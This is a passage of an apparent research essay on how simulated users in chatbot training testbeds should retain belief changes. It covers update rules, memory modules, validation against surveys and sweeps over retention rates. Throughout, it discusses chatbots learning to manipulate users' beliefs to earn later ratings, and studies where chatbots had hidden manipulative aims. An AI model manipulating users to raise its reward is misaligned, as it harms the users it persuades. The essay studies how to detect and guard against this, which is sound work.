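Ratings may also depend more on mood than on belief. A user might press thumbs up because the chatbot was warm and flattering, regardless of what they now believe about tax policy. If so, $a$ is close to zero for beliefs, and even a large error in the assumed retention of beliefs has little effect on reward. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model allows for this, because the user's changing state includes emotions as well as beliefs and preferences. The same calculation then applies to mood, with a different retention curve. If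 a good mood halved every day, less than 1 percent of it would remain after a week, so a simulated user that reset between weekly sessions would be almost accurate. Researchers therefore need to know what drives the ratings before they can tell which retention assumption is wrong. They could find out by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, then asking everyone to rate the same set of replies a week later.

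Simulated users may be so much easier or harder to persuade than people that retention matters little by comparison. Language models predict the size of human belief change poorly, and because the later gain is $a\,d\,S$, an error in the immediate shift $d$ matters as much as an equal proportional error in $S$. If a simulated user moves 50 points where a person would move 10, the later gain is five times too large. Replacing the human-like floor with permanence causes about the same error.

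Errors in persuadability and retention can affect the measured incentive differently. If the cost of a push is proportional to the shift it produces, doubling $d$ doubles both the gain and the cost, so the net incentive doubles but keeps its sign. A retention error changes the gain but not the immediate cost, so it can reverse the sign. Persuadability is also easier to check, because researchers can measure the immediate shift in one session but need a follow-up to measure how much remains.

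The hardest objection to answer is that most of the human follow-up data on AI persuasion comes from single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, while real users may return every day to one they trust. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents track users' changing beliefs, covers 10 to 50 sessions per user and describes a possible feedback loop in which a model repeatedly reinforces what the user already thinks. Such a loop could make a belief change grow from month to month. But many of the benchmark's dialogues are synthetic, and the human labels of the beliefs expressed in each session cannot show how long a real user's belief would last.

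Returning users might therefore keep much more than a seventh of a change after ten months, which would make assuming permanence more accurate and assuming a reset less accurate. Or they might tire of the chatbot's arguments and discount them, which would have the opposite effect. A simulator fitted to single conversations would still match the available human evidence better than either assumption does, but it could be badly wrong about the people who use a chatbot most.

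## Giving simulated users human-like retention

A designer of simulated users does not need to estimate retention if belief changes either reset fully or last permanently. For more realistic users, the designer has to estimate how much of each change fades, how fast it fades, and what happens when the user hears the other side or the same message again. These estimates also have to vary by person and topic, as human retention does.

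### A two-part update rule

Let $b_t$ be the user's belief, from 0 to 100, at the start of session t. It has three components:

$$b_t = c_t + F_t + L_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the belief of an identical copy of the user that the system never tries to persuade, $F_t$ is the fading part of the induced shift and $L_t$ is the lasting part. If the system pushes the user towards 100 in session t, the size of the push is

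$$u_t = k\,(100 - b_t),$$

and otherwise $u_t$ is zero. By the start of the next session, the two parts have become

$$F_{t+1} = (1-q_t)\,\varphi\,[F_t + (1-f)\,u_t], \qquad L_{t+1} = (1-q_t)\,[L_t + f\,u_t].$$

A share f of the belief shift from each push lasts. The rest fades, with a share φ of it surviving from one session to the next. Opposing messages between sessions remove a share $q_t$ of the whole shift.

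Most of this rule comes from equations that Curmei and colleagues proposed. The push is their mere-exposure rule with the message's position set to 100, and the fading part returns to zero as in their hedonic adaptation rule. The lasting part is an addition to their equations. With it, the effect of a single push follows the exponential curve with a floor when there are no opposing messages.

The following run uses the values from the illustrative fit, f = 0.14 and φ = 0.753 a week. The user starts at 45, and k is 10/55, so the first push is 10 points. The system pushes in sessions 1 and 3 and discusses something else in sessions 2 and 4. Between sessions 3 and 4 the user hears strong opposing arguments, which remove a fifth of the shift.

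| Moment | Fading part | Lasting part | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of session 1, after a push | 8.6 | 1.4 | 55.0 |
| Start of session 2 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Start of session 3 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 51.3 |
| End of session 3, after another push | 12.5 | 2.6 | 60.1 |
| Start of session 4, after opposing arguments | 7.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 |

A user who resets would start session 4 at 45, and one whose beliefs never fade and who ignores opposing arguments would start it at 63.2.

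$q_t$ should represent only unusual opposition, such as an election campaign or a deliberate correction. People in follow-up surveys heard ordinary opposing arguments between the waves, so estimates of f and φ already include the effect of those arguments. If $q_t$ included them as well, the simulation would subtract that effect twice.

The rule also makes the strong assumption that part of every push lasts, even when the system repeats an argument the user has already heard. With weekly pushes, the shift would reach about 43 points after a year and eventually take the user to the top of the scale. In a more cautious version, a repeated argument restores the shift only to its original 10 points, so the user would start session 4 at 51.3 instead of 54.6. Human experiments are too imprecise to show which version is right, so a testbed should run both.

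A designer can represent variation by drawing k, f and φ separately for each user-topic pair. Many users should have a k near zero. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 2,495 participants in online discussions and found that 1,379 did not change their opinion at all. If 55 percent of simulated users never move, the others must move 22 points on average to produce a mean shift of 10.

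### Forgetting a message without losing the belief

A person who read a persuasive article about a tax may still support the tax a month later without being able to repeat any of the article's arguments. In Lodge's experiment on fictitious candidates, people's evaluations reflected positions they could no longer recall. Someone can also remember an argument perfectly and no longer find it convincing, or never have accepted it. Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish remembering an argument from accepting it as evidence.

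A simulated user therefore needs separate records of what it remembers and what it believes. A belief that exists only as text in a prompt lasts exactly as long as the text stays there, regardless of how long a person would hold that belief.

### Memory modules with forgetting

Several designs from 2023 gave language-model agents a memory that fades. These designs mostly control which text the model receives, so they are not ready-made models of belief decay.

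*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village whose inhabitants keep a list of everything they observe. To choose which memories go into the prompt, the program adds three scores, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how closely a memory matches the present situation, and importance is a language model's rating of how much the event matters. Recency falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about 5.8 days.

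That half-life applies to a score used for ranking. Suppose a villager had a conversation about a tax last week, and someone now asks about it. The conversation might score 0.2 for recency, 0.5 for importance and 1 for relevance, a total of 1.7. This morning's breakfast might score 1, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. The conversation ranks higher, so the model receives its full text, which is as persuasive as it was on the first day. Retrieving the conversation also resets its recency.

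The villagers also form reflections, general conclusions the model draws from recent memories two or three times a day. A reflection such as "I support the tax" could stay in the prompt after the arguments for it had dropped out, much as a person can keep an attitude after forgetting the reasons for it. But the program ranks reflections by the same three scores as other memories, so conclusions have no separate retention rate.

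Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, based their module on the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. The retention of a memory is

$$R = e^{-t/S},$$

where t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it and S is its strength. In this formula, R measures memory of an item and S has nothing to do with the value of a push. Strength starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every recall, which also sets t back to zero. If t is in days, a memory that the chatbot never recalls has a retention of 0.09 percent after a week. One recall raises the figure a week later to 3 percent.

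This module stores what a chatbot remembers about its users, so it would need adapting to represent a user. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the chatbot recalled the right facts, using 194 questions about ten days of conversations with 15 simulated users. They did not test whether it forgot at a human rate, and they call the model "exploratory and highly simplified".

RecAgent, a simulator of people who use a recommender system, treats repetition differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents*, gave each simulated person a short-term and a long-term memory. An observation enters long-term memory only after enough similar observations have reinforced it. The program can later delete it, with a probability proportional to

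$$g = 1 - \frac{s+r}{2}\,\max(r^{\beta}, \delta),$$

where s is the memory's importance and r its recency, both between 0 and 1. The setting β controls how steeply the risk rises with age, and δ keeps some old memories available. With the invented values s = 0.5, β = 2 and δ = 0.3, g is 0.43 for a recent memory (r = 0.9) and 0.91 for an old one (r = 0.1).

RecAgent therefore represents re-exposure, which the two-part rule also needs, but applies it to the record of an event. In RecAgent, a single conversation might never reach long-term memory, although one conversation about a conspiracy theory changed people's beliefs for two months. Wang and colleagues evaluated the memory by asking annotators how informative and relevant the retrieved text was, which does not establish whether simulated users' opinions last as long as people's.

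All three modules therefore model the forgetting of messages. *Digital Life Project* (2023), a system for animated characters, comes closer to modeling belief loss because it applies the same forgetting curve to events and to "thoughts", which include attitudes. An attitude can become harder to retrieve with age, but when the program does retrieve it, the text expresses it as strongly as before.

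### Successors since 2025

*GATSim* (2025), a simulator of city travel, still scores memories by exponential recency decay. *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the forgetting curve among current ways to update a memory.

Other simulators learn what to keep in memory. RecVerse, the simulated shopper in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (2026), has separate memories for recent observations, events in the session and general preferences, and it chooses what to write to each as part of its actions. Its developers trained it first to imitate real shoppers and then by reinforcement learning on whole sessions. Learning from real behaviour could give a simulator human-like retention without a hand-written formula, but only if the records follow the same people for weeks, and RecVerse models a single long session.

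Belief Engine, the system that Yang and colleagues built, is the most useful of these successors for the present purpose, because it computes the agent's belief outside the language model. A program extracts the arguments from each message, scores their strength and adds up their effects as

$$\ell = \sum_i p_i \ln(1 + s_i w_i).$$

For argument i, $p_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the side it supports, $s_i$ is its strength from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. One setting sets the weight of the agent's original arguments, and another, called uptake, sets the weight of later arguments. The belief on a 0 to 100 scale is $100/(1+e^{-\ell})$.

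Suppose a user starts at 45 (ℓ = −0.20) and hears an argument of strength 0.8 with an uptake of 0.4. The argument adds 0.28 to ℓ and raises the belief to about 52. A different argument of the same strength then raises it to about 59. If the user instead hears the first argument again, the belief stays at about 52, because the program keeps only the stronger of two near-identical arguments. This treats re-exposure even more strictly than the cautious version of the two-part rule, in which a repeated argument restores what has faded.

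The program then gives the language model a position to express and a selection of the strongest arguments. The other arguments still count towards the agent's belief, so its opinion can rest partly on arguments that are not in its prompt. The method appears to control what the model writes. When Yang and colleagues assigned positions across the whole scale, a separate model's ratings of the resulting text correlated with the assigned positions at 0.96.

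The formula has no time term, so an accepted argument still has its full weight a year later. A designer could add retention by multiplying each later argument's contribution by $f + (1-f)\varphi^{n}$, where n is the number of sessions since the user heard it. Deleting old arguments from the program's records would be a poor substitute, because it would also erase the belief they produced.

### Predicting the immediate change

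A simulated user that retains belief change exactly as people do will still be inaccurate if its initial shift is the wrong size. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tests how well language models predict that initial shift. Its 1,035 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

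The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. The aim was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or beneficial. The other two had no manipulation. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot received the participant's profile. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other.

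Four language models then read each conversation, with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everybody would have done almost as well. Giving the models the participants' demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve their predictions.

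Existing methods for detecting manipulation did worse. Eight of the nine measures tested had no significant relation to the size of the belief change, and the ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with it. A testbed therefore cannot use a count of manipulative phrases to estimate how far a user's belief should move.

The study did not measure how long belief changes lasted, as its researchers acknowledge. It can help set k in the two-part rule, but not f or φ. A follow-up with the same design could also ask the models to predict ratings a month later. The researchers would have to decide when to debrief participants, because in the original study they revealed the hidden aims at the end of the session.

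### Validation against follow-up surveys

Curmei and colleagues recommend building a user model in four steps: state the psychological effect, write it as an equation, derive predictions, and test them on real data. They did not do the last step for their own rules. Testing a retention rule means fitting the model to early follow-ups and checking how well it predicts a later one that the designer has not used.

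One early follow-up is not enough to fit two parameters. The ten-day figure from Coppock's newspaper experiment, 52 percent, fits either a fast-fading shift with no floor or a floor of 52 percent. The 30-day result fits a large floor better. A designer who had only the ten-day figure could not borrow φ = 0.753 from the example above, because that value cannot describe this experiment. At that rate, 67 percent of the effect would remain after ten days even with no floor, more than the 52 percent observed.

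For conversations with AI, a good test would fit f and φ to surveys at one week and one month, then predict the results of a survey at ten months. The prediction should also beat two simple alternatives, one assuming no fading after the first month and the other assuming complete fading. Passing would be weak evidence if the last survey were small. In the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the data were compatible with any retention from about 3 to 26 percent, so models with very different floors would all have passed.

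Simulated users can match people's average beliefs even when they predict individuals poorly. For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. They had six language models simulate every participant, giving each model the same comments and that person's real starting opinion. Five of the six showed no systematic error. GPT-5 Mini's average final opinion differed from the human average by only 0.01 on a five-point scale, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82.

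All six models produced a distribution of final opinions that differed from the human one. The simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and most models gave too few extreme answers. In a testbed built on these models, nearly everyone would shift slightly, whereas in reality a minority of people shift a lot. The testbed could therefore hide the incentive to find that minority.

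Validation has to compare simulated users with real people on the mean belief change, the share whose beliefs do not change, and the size of the large changes. It should do this both immediately and at follow-up, because a simulator could match the initial distribution and then make every user's belief change fade at the same rate.

Yang and colleagues set a demanding standard for such a test by fitting their settings on some of the human discussions and predicting final opinions in the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming that nobody changed. The improvement is small because most people did not change. Errors were much lower when they fitted separate settings for people who had moved towards the arguments they received, but that grouping requires knowing the final opinions in advance.

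In their 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a model of user behaviour could generalise. They trained the model on 7,500 recorded histories, checked it on another 2,500, and then had it predict how preferences would change with a random recommender. It reproduced the general pattern. Testbed designers need this kind of generalisation because a chatbot in training will try strategies that no survey covered. However, the users in the study were simulated, so the result does not show that the method works with people.

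#### The simulated control group

Retention is measured as a difference between a treated group and a control group, so the simulated control group needs checking too. In real surveys, control participants change their answers because of news, mood and imprecise use of the scale. A designer can give simulated controls a neutral conversation, survey them after the same delays as human controls, and compare the average and spread of the changes in the two groups.

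Language models can fail this check in opposite ways. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that simulated people's descriptions of their own characteristics hardly changed within or between conversations, while outside observers saw the assigned character fade during long ones. Pohl and colleagues found a pull towards neutral answers and warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a simulation moves opinions further from the human starting point. Without a simulated control group, a researcher would mistake that drift for persuasion.

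An unchanging answer is also poor evidence that a belief has lasted. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had simulated users rate four aspects of their own experience on five-point scales during a conversation. In 8.2 to 82.0 percent of sessions, depending on the language model, none of the four ratings changed. A model that keeps repeating the same number would appear to have perfect retention. Computing the belief with a formula outside the model avoids this problem, but the designer then has to justify the formula.

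### Reporting results across a range of retention

Nobody has surveyed people often enough after AI conversations to fit such a rule with confidence. Until someone does, researchers can train the same system several times, varying per-session retention from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1, and report what it learns at each value. This takes more computing time but needs no new human data.

The next table shows how the choice of values affects S, the number of full-strength sessions that a fading shift is equivalent to, for a year of weekly sessions with γ = 0.99. The last column uses the earlier assumption that each point of agreement adds 0.02 to a later rating.

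| ρ per week | S | Largest loss in the present rating that a 10-point push can repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 15.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 31.6 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 39.7 | 7.9 |

More than 90% of the increase in S occurs above ρ = 0.75. A researcher who tested only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 could see manipulation appear only at 1 and be unable to tell whether it required permanent beliefs or just a ρ of 0.9. Most of the tested values should therefore be close to 1.

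The sweep can show whether a conclusion depends on retention. If a chatbot manipulates users even at ρ = 0, the behaviour does not depend on lasting belief change. If it starts only above ρ = 0.95, the question for human studies narrows to whether people retain that much from one session to the next. A safeguard that works at every value of ρ is a better choice than one that works only at ρ = 0.

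But researchers cannot tell from the sweep which value of ρ is right for people, and there is no particular reason to favor the middle of the range. A constant ρ also cannot reproduce a change that partly lasts. Over 52 weeks, one push has about the same total effect under ρ = 0.9 as under the curve with a 14 percent floor. Over ten weeks, its total effect is about 50 percent larger under ρ = 0.9. Researchers should therefore run the two-part rule alongside the sweep, including a version in which a few users keep all of the change and the rest keep none.

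For each value of ρ, researchers should report how often the system pushes the simulated user's beliefs and how large each push is, because the system has an incentive to make many small pushes when beliefs fade and a single large one when they are permanent.

A flat result across the whole range could also mean that training was too weak to find a strategy that increases reward, as may have happened when Williams and colleagues trained over ten steps. To check, researchers can add a harmless action with a known delayed benefit, such as asking a question that lowers the current rating by 1 point but raises later ratings by 3 in total. If the system does not learn to ask the question, its failure to learn manipulation with a similar benefit is not evidence of safety.
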